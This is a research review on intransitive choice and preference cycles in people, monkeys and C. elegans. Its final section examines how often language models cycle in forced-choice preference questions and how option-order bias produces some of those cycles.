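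Four failures in 107 could be more than chance would produce, even though that is less than 5 percent. A test at the 5 percent level gives false alarms 5 percent of the time only if the true rates lie on the edge of what the hypothesis allows. False alarms are much rarer when the rates lie well inside. Both failures in the new experiment also came from the same student, with p-values below 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation for that student's choices.

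Pooling is a bigger problem, because it can hide cycles even when many members of a group have them. The new experiment avoided pooling, but it could detect only fairly strong cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test would detect 77 percent of violations. They based this on 1,000 simulated experiments, each using a set of rates picked at random from those a mixture of rankings excludes. None of the simulated results looked consistent with a mixture, which suggests that most of these violations were large. Someone who follows a cycle 70 percent of the time would be much harder to detect with 20 repetitions.

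Ranyard and colleagues replied with a reanalysis of Tversky's data and four replications. According to their review, earlier Bayesian analyses had found strong evidence against a mixture of rankings for about a quarter of participants. The share may be lower among people in general, because some of the studies selected participants who seemed likely to cycle.

They also compared two models that could explain the cycles. In one, people ignore a difference in chances or prizes if it is below a threshold. In the other, people weigh every difference, but not in proportion to its size. For two-thirds of the participants for whom they could make predictions, one of these models, in a version that predicts violations of weak stochastic transitivity, fitted well and fitted best. For about a fifth of all participants, the model in which people weigh every difference fitted significantly better than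 the threshold model, so overlooking small differences can't explain everyone's cycles.

### Gambles built to make people cycle

Butler and Pogrebna looked for preference cycles among gambles based on the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. Someone who follows the most-probable-winner rule, always choosing whichever of two gambles is more likely to pay more, would have cyclic preferences over most of the study's sets of three gambles. The researchers also gave the riskier gambles higher average payoffs, and expected this might push some people into the opposite cycle.

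Cycles made up 26.5 percent of the response patterns, excluding one control triple. Butler and Pogrebna compared the cycle rates with 5 percent because two earlier researchers had challenged anyone to show that intransitive models describe more than 5 percent of people. This is a weak comparison, since coin flips produce cycles 25 percent of the time. Choices that each follow a newly drawn ranking can produce them up to a third of the time.

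Only the triple of X, Y and Z described earlier, in which Y pays £10 for certain, clearly exceeded that limit. It produced cycles in 59 percent of patterns in the first round and 60 percent in the second. A small change to the prizes eliminated most of the cycles. When X's lowest prize rose from £3 to £5 and Z's prizes changed from £27, £5 and £5 to £30, £3 and £3, the number of cycles fell from 119 in 200 patterns to 42.

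Noise around a single ranking also does not explain which participants cycled more. The 51 participants who changed their answers least between rounds averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, while the others averaged 4.6. If noise had caused the cycles, the more consistent participants should have had fewer of them.

Butler and Pogrebna also tested shifting rankings by asking people to rank all three gambles together. If people use the same mixture of rankings in both tasks, they can't put Y first among three gambles more often than they choose Y over Z. They chose Y over Z 35.5 percent of the time but put Y first 48.5 percent of the time. They chose Z over Y in 129 of 200 choices, but in 97 of those cases they ranked Y above Z when X was also available. This counts against a fixed mixture of rankings, though people may compare three gambles differently from two.

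The cycles give little support to majority rule. Cycles made up 26 percent of all patterns: about 19 percent went in the opposite direction to the one the most-probable-winner rule predicts, and only 7 percent went in the predicted direction.

### Why Birnbaum rejected both explanations

Birnbaum reanalysed these choices with the true-and-error model. In eight of the 11 triples, the model fitted significantly worse when it excluded the two cyclic patterns, so one-off mistakes by people with consistent rankings couldn't explain those choices. Averaged over all triples, an estimated 18 percent of participants had the cycle opposite to the one that the most-probable-winner rule predicts.

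That rule implies the same cycle in eight of the triples, so anyone who uses it should have that cycle in all eight. But at most seven of the 100 participants repeated the cycle in both rounds in any one triple, and nobody did in three of the eight. Five people also repeated the cycle in another triple, where the rule implies a consistent ranking. So even the cycles that match the rule are poor evidence that people were using it.

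The individual estimates are somewhat uncertain. In the triple with the most cycles, the model fitted badly, and the estimated share of people with the predicted cycle was 37 percent even though nobody had repeated it. Setting that share to zero hardly changed the fit. The evidence for the opposite cycle is stronger, because many people repeated it and the model fitted well in two other triples where it also appeared.

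In a later experiment with many more repetitions, Birnbaum (2021) asked 22 people to make each choice 60 times over 30 sessions and analysed each person separately. Most were consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Only one of the seven had violations that fitted the most-probable-winner rule. Some answers may not reflect careful choices, since five participants picked a plainly worse gamble in more than half of the test trials that offered one.

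### Cycles made of fast choices

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied their response-time test to two existing data sets. In the first, 60 people each made 960 choices between gambles, facing every pair 12 times under each of four conditions. In the second, 30 people chose 20 times from each of ten pairs while in a brain scanner.

They first counted violations of weak stochastic transitivity, including loops of more than three gambles. They classed a choice as fast if the person's average response time for that pair was below that person's median for all decisions.

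| | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles that violated weak stochastic transitivity | 20.6% | 15.4% |
| Violations in which every choice was fast | 54% | 90% |
| Possible cycles for which the formal test settled every preference | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Settled cases in which the preferences were cyclic | 19.2% | 13.8% |

A cycle made only of fast choices is hard to attribute to indecision. The formal test is stricter and leaves many cases undecided. It identified cyclic preferences in very roughly 4 percent of all possible cycles in the first data set and 7 percent in the second (the product of the last two rows). Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound and call the evidence conclusive.

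That claim is too strong, because their theorem applies to a person's true choice rates and response times, while they estimated both from only 12 or 20 choices per pair and did not allow for sampling error. In one of their examples, a participant chose a 41 percent chance of $400 over a 38 percent chance of $425 in 65 percent of trials, chose the $425 gamble over a 35 percent chance of $450 in 90 percent, and chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60 percent. The test classified this as a genuine cycle. But 60 percent of 20 choices is only 12, and a person with no preference between the last two gambles would choose the $450 one at least that often about a quarter of the time.

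The most frequent cycles usually involved small trade-offs that people accepted one at a time and then undid. In the first data set, the shortest of these cycles involved three gambles:

| Choice | Chosen gamble | Rejected gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21.62 with chance 10/24 | $22.89 with chance 9/24 |
| 2 | $20.35 with chance 11/24 | $21.62 with chance 10/24 |
| 3 | $22.89 with chance 9/24 | $20.35 with chance 11/24 |

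The person twice gives up $1.27 for a slightly better chance of winning, then gives up both improvements to get the $2.54 back. Of the 48 cases in which the test could determine all three preferences, 28 showed this cycle. None of the ten most frequent cycles came from the set of gambles whose prizes were further apart.

This cycle runs in the opposite direction from Tversky's. His students took the larger prize when the gambles were close and the better chance when they were far apart, as did many people in the second data set. A rule that ignores small differences in chance explains Tversky's cycle, but the cycle in the table requires a rule that ignores small differences in prize. If both come from thresholds, either people differ in which attribute they put first, or the experiment influences which one they put first.

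### Changing the display

The strongest recent evidence about the cause comes from experiments that vary how the options are displayed. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that put each choice on a single display and used the test that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. Some people violated transitivity, but far fewer did when the display made it easier to combine all the information about one option. *Violations of choice transitivity depend on “within-attribute” vs. “within-alternative” processes*, an earlier abstract on three such experiments, reports that grouping the same information by attribute produced more violations than grouping it by option.

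We would expect this if cycles come from comparing options one attribute at a time. Regrouping the information doesn't change which criteria a person cares about, so the number of criteria can't explain the difference between the displays. It may still matter whether the options have more than one attribute.

Cycles are also uncommon in some choices that clearly involve several concerns. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets* (2025) asked 76 people to choose between ways of dividing a budget into three parts, and 69 of them never cycled within any group of related choices. One of the exceptions preferred 25–50–25 to 42–32–26 and 42–32–26 to 25–32–43, but chose 25–32–43 over 25–50–25. Most people's rankings changed from group to group without producing a cycle within any of them. Only 26 people kept the same order of preference when the researchers altered the budgets by different amounts.

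In their review, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report frequent violations of transitivity in choices between sound systems, flight plans and software packages. The evidence is weaker for choices between medical treatments and between sexual partners. They also cite studies in which neither age nor alcohol made much difference.

### How common stable cycles are, and what causes them

Estimates of how many people have stable cycles depend heavily on the method. Regenwetter and colleagues found one clear case among 18 unscreened students, and Birnbaum found seven among 22 people, though some of the seven cycled only part of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite two earlier analyses of the brain-scanner data. In one, models that allow cycles best described seven of the 30 participants. In the other, a model that violates weak stochastic transitivity fitted 14 of them well.

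Perhaps a quarter of people will cycle repeatedly over gambles that researchers have designed to produce cycles, though the share can reach about half for particular gambles. The share is probably much lower for ordinary choices, because small changes in prizes or spacing removed most of the cycles even in these experiments.

None of these studies shows that several criteria caused the cycles. Tversky's gambles have only two attributes, too few for majority rule to produce a cycle without a tie-breaking rule. The cycles in his experiment could come from two criteria and a threshold, as the student's explanation suggests, but a single comparative evaluator can reproduce the same choices. Butler and Pogrebna's gambles were much better suited to producing cycles by majority rule, but most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one majority rule predicts.

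The job-candidate experiment by Tsetsos and colleagues comes closest to showing several criteria inside one person, because the candidates had three separate attributes and nearly half the participants cycled in the majority direction. However, people showed the same tendency when they judged only the height of bars. Together with the effect of the display, this makes attribute-by-attribute comparison the best-supported explanation for many of the stable cycles. We can't infer from such comparisons whether a person has several competing values, because someone who only wants to win money can compare gambles in the same way.

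## Common value signals and attribute-by-attribute comparison in nervous systems

People often compare options one attribute at a time, but their choices and eye movements can't show whether the brain still works out a total value for each option before choosing, or whether the attributes compete directly without a total. This matters because fixed totals can't produce a stable preference cycle.

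On the first view, the brain converts everything it knows about an option into an amount of a "common currency", which lets it compare an ice cream with a magazine. *Representations of Value in the Brain* points out that, if so, the nervous system should contain an abstract signal of value. On the second view, the brain compares price with price and taste with taste, and each comparison adds support for one of the options.

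| | One value for each option | Separate comparison of attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | The signal for an option stays the same whatever the alternative | Signals for each attribute depend on both options |
| Brain damage | Losing the value signal disturbs choices between goods of every kind | Losing one comparison shifts choices towards the other attributes |
| Choices | Repeated choices are transitive, apart from noise and changes over time | Stable cycles are possible |

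Transitive choices are compatible with both a common value signal and attribute-by-attribute comparison, since separate comparisons can give the same result as a weighted sum, but a stable preference cycle counts against a common value signal.

### Neurons that track value

The best evidence for a value signal comes from monkeys choosing between juices. In 2006 Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, and used the monkeys' choices to work out how much each juice was worth to them. According to *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, some cells tracked the value of one of the juices offered, some tracked which juice the monkey chose, and some tracked how much the chosen juice was worth.

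Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, reported that a cell's response to one good usually doesn't depend on what else is available. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example that the cells would respond to steak in the same way whether the alternative was salmon or lobster. It quotes Padoa-Schioppa's conclusion: "If the values are menu invariant, preferences will be transitive." That follows only if choices depend on these values alone. If a separate comparison of attributes also influences the choice, preferences can cycle even when the value signal for each good stays the same.

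A cell might also seem to track value when it tracks a property such as sweetness. McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014) raised this possibility, but in a published *Correction* they pointed to an argument against it from the 2006 data. If a monkey values one juice twice as much as another, a value cell's response should rise twice as steeply with the amount of the first juice. The ratio of the slopes did follow the juices' relative value from session to session. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a 2025 review, cites as further support that orbitofrontal cells encode the reward associated with an odour, but less so once the animal has drunk its fill of the matching juice.

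The same region also carries information about separate attributes. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, offered monkeys bundles of two juices. Some neurons combined both juices into one signal, which was the same for bundles the monkey liked equally. Other neurons encoded the two juices separately. Recordings alone can't show which kind of signal determines the choice.

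In people, the main candidate for a value signal is activity in the ventromedial frontal lobe, on the underside and inner surface of the front of the brain. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (Yu, Dana and Kable, 2022) cites Levy and Glimcher's review *The root of all value* (2012) as part of the evidence that this activity rises with the subjective value of many kinds of goods. Walasek and Brown's *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues against a common currency, but reports a study in which activity in part of this region tracked the exchange rate between money and attractive faces.

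Overlapping activity is weaker evidence for a common value signal than it seems. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that more rewarding things also attract more attention, so a region could be responding to how important an option is rather than how good it is.

Electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias or disrupt monkeys' choices, but *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off the medial part of the region made no difference. Stimulation could disturb a decision the brain can make without the region, so its effects don't prove that choices normally depend on it.

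### Attributes in competition

Hunt, Dolan and Behrens (2014) proposed that the brain compares options both attribute by attribute and as wholes. In their model, as Perkins, Gillis and Rich (2024) describe it in *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons*, options inhibit each other at both levels, and both competitions feed into the choice.

Perkins and colleagues tested whether two macaques compare options attribute by attribute. The monkeys chose between options that differed in the sweetness of a sugar solution and the chance of receiving it. Each option appeared as two bars, one for each attribute. A bar's colour indicated whether a taller bar was better or worse.

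The monkeys' choices became less accurate and more variable only when the two sweetness bars, or the two probability bars, followed different rules. This is the result expected if they compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability. If they had first worked out a total for each option, they should have struggled when one option's two bars followed different rules. Their gaze also moved between like attributes more than between the two attributes of one option.

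The display may have encouraged this. When two sweetness bars follow the same rule, a monkey can compare their heights without working out what either height means. The gaze analysis also leaves out a quarter of one monkey's trials and two-fifths of the other's, because those trials had no glances before the final look at the chosen option.

An animal might not always compare options the same way. *Excitatory-inhibitory tone shapes decision strategies in a hierarchical neural network model* describes simulated networks that choose between options with two attributes. Changing the balance of excitation and inhibition in the middle layer was enough to change how the networks decided.

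### Whether choosing requires value signals

Hayden and Niv (2021) questioned whether the brain needs to calculate value to make a choice. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, sets out their arguments and replies to them.

One argument against a common currency comes from reinforcement learning, where some methods use rewards to adjust the probability of each action directly. An agent trained this way on rock, paper, scissors can learn to play each move a third of the time, but that probability doesn't represent the move's value. Sripada replies that the rewards are themselves a common currency, even if the agent doesn't consult them when it acts.

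This reply supports a role for value but doesn't explain why choices should be transitive. An agent rewarded for picking the winner from each pair of nontransitive dice would learn the gambler's cyclic choices, even though a single measure of reward guided all its learning.

Hayden and Niv also point out that people often use shortcuts, such as deciding by the most important attribute on which the options differ. Sripada concedes that someone using a shortcut doesn't choose by comparing the options' overall values, but argues that people use value to learn which shortcut suits which problem.

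Other critics cite cases in which a third option changes people's preference between the first two. Suppose people like two job candidates about equally, A for personality and B for work ethic. Adding a candidate who closely resembles A takes support mainly from A. Sripada explains this with a sequential sampling model in which the chooser's attention moves at random between attributes, and the chooser compares the candidates on one attribute at a time. When attention falls on personality, A shares its advantage with the similar candidate.

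Sripada counts this as a common-currency model because all the comparisons add up on one scale. But each option's total depends on which other options are present, and such a model can produce preference cycles if differences don't contribute to the total in proportion to their size. Evidence for a common currency in this broad sense therefore doesn't rule out built-in cycles. Ruling them out requires evidence for the stricter claim that the brain fixes an option's value before comparing it with anything.

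### Lesions: lost integration or added noise

*Economic and social values in the brain* recounts early observations that people with ventromedial frontal damage can be indecisive and show poor judgement. Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed*, summarise two experiments on inconsistent preferences. Fellows and Farah (2007) found that patients with ventromedial damage made more intransitive choices among famous people, colours and foods. They also tested patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe, and argued that the effect was specific to the ventromedial region. Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, used a method from experimental economics and found that patients' choices between real foods didn't consistently maximise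 subjective value.

These results have two possible explanations. Patients may have lost the ability to combine what they know about an option into a single value, and instead choose by rules that don't produce a consistent ranking, in which case they would repeat the same cycles. Or they may still rank the options, but with values that fluctuate more from one choice to the next.

Yu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by asking people to choose among artworks, chocolate brands and gambles. For five options of each kind, participants chose between every pair 15 times, which allowed a test of the triangle inequality. For another 10 or 11 options, they chose between every pair once. The researchers ranked these options by how often each participant chose them, then counted choices of a lower-ranked option over a higher-ranked one, each of which belongs to at least one cycle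 of three options.

| | Ventromedial damage (13 people) | Other frontal damage (10 people) | No damage (20 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that significantly violated a mixture of rankings | 0 of 39 | 1 of 30 | 5 of 60 |
| Single choices that were part of a cycle | 9.9% | 9.1% | 5.7% |
| Estimated noise in the decision process | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the patients' preferences were transitive but unstable. The zero in the top row supports this less than it appears to, because noise makes the test easier to pass. One patient's choice rates for the five artworks all lay between 53 and 73 percent, and no combination of rates in that range can violate the triangle inequality. That much noise could hide a cyclic preference.

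Response times give better evidence of added noise. When patients with ventromedial damage chose against their own ranking, they took 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for people without damage. Extra noise would make these choices faster because it pushes the evidence to a decision threshold sooner. Patients with higher noise estimates also made more cyclical choices in the separate set of questions.

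Inconsistency isn't specific to ventromedial damage either. The patients with other frontal damage made almost as many cyclical choices as those with ventromedial damage, contrary to the earlier finding. *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* reports that 6.1 percent of choices were intransitive among people with damage to the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, compared with 2.8 percent among people without damage. Memory depends heavily on the hippocampus, so these patients may have had trouble recalling what they liked about each option.

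Added noise explains these results better than lost integration does, but the studies hardly test how the brain combines attributes, because an experimenter can't easily change one attribute of an artwork or a famous person without changing the others. Vaidya and Fellows (2020), in *Under construction*, reviewed studies of options with several attributes, including some of people with frontal damage, and concluded that the mechanism for combining attributes remains unclear.

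### Brain activity during intransitive choice

In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (2010), Kalenscher, Tobler and colleagues scanned people's brains while they chose between gambles modelled on Tversky's. The five gambles ran from a 29 percent chance of $500 (gamble A) to a 41 percent chance of $400 (gamble E). One participant chose A over B every time, B over C 80 percent of the time and C over A 95 percent of the time. These rates add up to 2.75, above the limit of 2 for a mixture of rankings.

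For each pair of gambles, Kalenscher and colleagues calculated the log-odds of choosing one over the other and looked for brain areas whose activity tracked these log-odds. They found several, including parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex. In these areas, activity was higher for choices of the first gamble than the second and higher for the second than the third, but lower for the first than the third.

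This pattern isn't independent evidence of cyclic values in the brain. The log-odds come from the participants' own cyclic choices, so any brain area whose activity tracks the log-odds must show a cyclic pattern, as Kalenscher and colleagues acknowledge. The log-odds also change sign when the two gambles swap places, which makes them a skew-symmetric comparison. A brain area could track them whether they came from one comparative evaluator or from several attributes. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where a common-currency theory would predict a value signal, activity fell as the log-odds of the chosen gamble rose. Kalenscher and colleagues suggest this area may have been tracking the rejected gamble.

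Another of their results bears more directly on separate attributes. People classed as intransitive tended to choose as Tversky's students had, putting prizes first only when two gambles were close. Posterior insula activity peaked when prizes seemed to matter most, and posterior cingulate activity peaked when chances did. Neither area distinguished small from large differences in control trials where the gambles differed in only one attribute, so the areas weren't simply registering the size of a difference. But the researchers estimated these priorities from the choices as well, and the priorities changed steadily with the distance between the gambles, so something else that changes with distance could explain the activity.

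The study also depends on correctly identifying which people have intransitive preferences. Kalenscher and colleagues used an index of how much a person's choice rates would have to change to remove every cycle, and classed 17 of 27 people as intransitive. In a commentary on the study, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected that no model of choice justifies this index. They used Bayes factors on data from 30 participants to compare two transitive models (a mixture of rankings and a single ranking with errors) with models that allow cycles.

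| Best description according to Brown and colleagues | Index says intransitive (18 people) | Index says transitive (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| A model that allows cycles | 6 | 1 |
| A transitive model | 3 | 11 |
| Undecided | 9 | 0 |

The index identified people with transitive preferences well, but only a third of those it classified as intransitive were clearly best described by a model that allows cycles. Two of the undecided cases also had strong evidence against both transitive models, but Brown and colleagues couldn't tell which of the other models was better. That makes eight people out of 30 whose choices are hard to reconcile with transitive preferences. The brain averages probably mixed people like these with others whose rankings merely shifted.

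Shifting rankings would also undermine the method. Kalenscher and colleagues assumed that someone who chose a usually rejected gamble had made an error, and that the brain still registered its low value. They accept that their approach would be in doubt if the person had instead briefly preferred that gamble. Brown and colleagues recommend checking whether brain activity differs between people whose choices fit a mixture of rankings and people whose choices fit one ranking with errors.

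### A cycle traced to single sensory neurons

The cause of a cycle is easier to find in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues put worms in the middle of a dish with different odours or salts near the edge and counted how many went to each. In more than 85 percent of pairs, the worms preferred whichever option attracted them more strongly on its own. Cycles were rare, occurring in 3 percent of the 243 triples of different substances that the researchers could classify reliably.

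In one robust cycle, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. To find out why, Iwanir and colleagues filled the dish with a background of one odour and tested the worms' response to another. A moderate background of diacetyl turned their attraction to trimethylthiazole into repulsion, but a background of trimethylthiazole didn't affect their attraction to diacetyl. Trimethylthiazole and isoamyl alcohol showed a milder one-sided effect.

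A pair of sensory neurons called AWA responds to both diacetyl and trimethylthiazole. Iwanir and colleagues used mutant worms to test its role:

- Worms with defective AWA neurons avoided trimethylthiazole even without diacetyl. Other neurons must therefore produce a repulsion that AWA normally outweighs.
- Worms without the diacetyl receptor on AWA approached trimethylthiazole as usual, and continued to do so when the dish was full of diacetyl.

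The reversal therefore depends on diacetyl acting through one receptor on one type of neuron. Diacetyl weakens AWA's response to trimethylthiazole, so the repulsion dominates. This is much stronger causal evidence than a brain scan can provide, but Iwanir and colleagues tested the mutants only against background odours and didn't show that removing the receptor eliminates the whole cycle.

A related experiment also points to interference between odours that share neurons. In *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, Cohen, Teichman and colleagues added a third odour to a choice between two others. This could reverse the worms' preference when the third odour acted on neurons that detect only one of the two, but not when it affected both evenly. In mutants with an extra copy of the shared neuron, a lower concentration was enough to reverse the preference.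 Cohen and colleagues didn't test for cycles, but the interference they describe makes an option's attractiveness depend on what else is present, as in the diacetyl experiment.

The worm's cycle doesn't require separate evaluators that each rank the three odours. A worm could go wherever the attraction is strongest and still cycle, because diacetyl changes how attractive trimethylthiazole is. Trimethylthiazole does cause some conflict inside the worm, attracting it through some neurons and repelling it through others, but neither response has to rank all three odours. Iwanir and colleagues caution that mammalian brains are organised very differently, and that irrational choices there may arise from interactions between brain regions. Even so, the worm shows that a stable cycle can begin in the senses, before an animal compares its options.

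## How often language models cycle, and how much the questioning causes

In some ways a language model is easier to study than a person or a worm. It doesn't get hungry, and researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times, each in a new conversation, so its earlier answers can't affect later ones. But its only information about the options is the text of the question, and small details of that text, such as which option comes first, can change its answer. Such details cause some of the cycles researchers have counted, and probably most of them in weaker models.

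### Asking a model what it prefers

The usual method is a forced choice between two options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They asked the models which state of the world they would prefer and told them to answer only "A" or "B". Without such an instruction, models often avoid the question. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train models to hedge when asked for a value judgment, and that a forced choice gets around this.

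A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, explain that the model computes a score for every possible next token, and that these scores set each token's probability. If "A" scores 0.2 higher than "B", the model answers A about 55 percent of the time. When developers publish a model's weights, researchers can read the scores directly to measure how strongly it leans towards an answer. Otherwise, they repeat the question and count the answers.

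These probabilities also depend on a setting called temperature. At the usual value of 1, the model answers A 55 percent of the time in this example. At 0, it nearly always writes the token with the highest score, so a slight preference looks like certainty. A cycle may therefore consist of three slight preferences. Buchanan and Foster also point out that the scores within a single question always rank the options consistently. A cycle can arise only between questions, when an option's score changes with the text around it.

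Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked about each pair in both orders, ten times per order. They also tried other labels (such as "Red" and "Blue") and seven languages, and GPT-4o's estimated utilities remained highly correlated. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found less stability across languages. Translating 18 dilemmas into English reversed between two and six of each model's choices.

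### How a bias towards the first option creates a cycle

A model can have a consistent ranking and still produce a cycle if it favours whichever option comes first. Suppose A scores 0.5 more than B, and B scores 0.5 more than C, but the model adds 1.5 to the score of the first option in any question. The model always picks the option with the higher total.

| Question | Lead of the first option | Choice | Same pair, order swapped | Lead of the first option | Choice |
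|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 2 | A | B or A | 1 | B |
| B or C | 2 | B | C or B | 1 | C |
| C or A | 0.5 | C | A or C | 2.5 | A |

A researcher who asked only the questions on the left would see the model choose A over B, B over C and C over A, while one who asked only the questions on the right would see the opposite cycle. With a smaller bonus of 0.8, the model would choose A over C in either order, so only the cycle on the right would remain.

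Asking in both orders removes these cycles. If the researcher can read the scores, the bonus cancels out, leaving the true leads. For A and B, the true lead is half the difference between the leads in the two orders, (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. If the researcher sees only the answers, each option wins once in every pair, and the model looks indifferent. Averaging the answers over both orders can therefore hide a real ranking, or make a model that ignores the options look as if it had judged them equal.

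Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference by giving the same letter whichever order the options come in. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was raised to $10,000, and it chose the car when the amount was $1,000. This shows that the model was responding to the options, but not that it was exactly indifferent at $3,000, because in the example above a model with a clear ranking also gives the same letter in both orders.

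The order of the options decides a large share of answers in some experiments. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 runs in which models chose between two texts. Between 8 and 84 percent of the choices in a run depended on the order, with a median of 40 percent. The bias can also change when the question stays the same. In two runs of the same comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11 percent of the time and then 49 percent.

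Position bias also depends on how similar the options are. Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between investment portfolios that varied in expected return and risk, and found position bias when the portfolios were identical or nearly so.

### Cycles in models' own choices

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, asked ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 to choose between pairs of gambles from five sets, including Tversky's. They presented every pair in both orders and in six formats, which varied how the prizes and chances appeared, and repeated each question with ten random seeds. The models made 60,000 choices in total, answering each time with a single token.

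They then ran 600 tests, half for weak stochastic transitivity and half for a mixture of rankings. Only 11 gave substantial evidence against the condition being tested, ten of them against a mixture of rankings. All 11 involved models that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or following instructions, and seven involved one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six came from the format that used dollar signs and percentages, although the format didn't change the gambles.

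Song and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the models' answers more variable. But the models without fine-tuning may also have passed the test too easily. The study combined results from the two orders in which each pair of gambles was presented, so a model that always chose the first gamble would appear to choose each one 50 percent of the time. A mixture of rankings can easily produce such rates, so a model could pass without having any ranking.

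Buchanan and Foster checked for position bias by offering twelve models two identical portfolios. Some, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, gave almost all the probability to one label. After correcting for position, they looked at triples in which a model preferred the first portfolio to the second and the second to the third, or the reverse. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and three other models never completed a cycle, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest rate, at 14 percent. So a model can have a strong position bias but still rank the options consistently after the correction. However, the portfolios had only two attributes, too few for majority rule across them to produce a cycle on its own.

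The best-known trend comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who tested 23 models on 500 outcomes and found that cycles became much rarer as models became more capable, falling below 1 percent of triples in the largest models. A model with a single ranking that erred in 1 percent of its choices would also cycle in about 1 percent of triples. The outcomes ranged from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating Earth, so many of the choices were probably easy for any model that understood them.

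### When models have to do what they choose

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tried to give the choices consequences by making 20 models start on whichever task they picked. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, they chose between questions to answer, mostly from Quora. In another, they chose between work tasks from GDPval, a benchmark that covers 44 occupations.

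More capable models tended to cycle less on the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle rate. But Wang and colleagues set the order within each pair at random and counted cycles in the raw answers, so a model that always picked the first question would cycle in about a quarter of triples. Some models came close to always picking the first option. On the work tasks, for example, Llama 3.3 70B favoured it by odds of 257 to one when the tasks were otherwise equally attractive.

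Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that would pick the option in one particular position at least 76 percent of the time when the options were equally attractive.

| | Models left | Correlation with capability | p-value | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions, all models | 20 | −0.67 | below 0.01 | −0.65 | below 0.01 |
| Quora questions, without strongly biased models | 14 | −0.60 | 0.02 | −0.43 | 0.13 |
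| Work tasks, without strongly biased models | 13 | −0.25 | 0.42 | −0.22 | 0.48 |

The trend weakened on the Quora questions but probably didn't disappear. Little evidence of it remained on the work tasks, though 13 models are too few to rule it out. The correlation was −0.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.70 to 0.35. Five of the seven models that Wang and colleagues dropped were also among the eight least capable, and the narrower range of capability that remained made any trend harder to detect.

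Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models, because a model with cyclic choices is incoherent whether the cycles come from position bias or an inconsistent utility function. That is reasonable if the question is whether someone could exploit the model. But the cause matters when cycles are used as evidence that a model has several evaluation criteria. A criterion ranks the options themselves, and their position is only part of how the question is presented, so a cycle caused by position bias is not evidence of how the model evaluates the tasks.

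### Cycles in models that judge text

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo which of two answers followed an instruction better. They ran the judges at temperature 0 and averaged the judges' probabilities over both orders of the answers.

GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate was 4.0 percent when the three answers came from models of clearly different quality and 8.5 percent when the models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 21 and 23 percent in every condition, close to the 25 percent expected if each verdict were a coin flip. For over 96 percent of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts.

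Position bias can't explain all of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles, because some occurred on instructions where swapping the order of the answers changed none of its verdicts. Xu and colleagues attribute these cycles to the judge's "latent comparison criteria", which could work like rock, paper, scissors when answers are similar in quality. But they didn't identify the criteria, and a single evaluator that compares answers directly could produce the same cycles.

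When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models it judged. A judge can therefore produce a consistent overall ranking even if it cycles on individual instructions.

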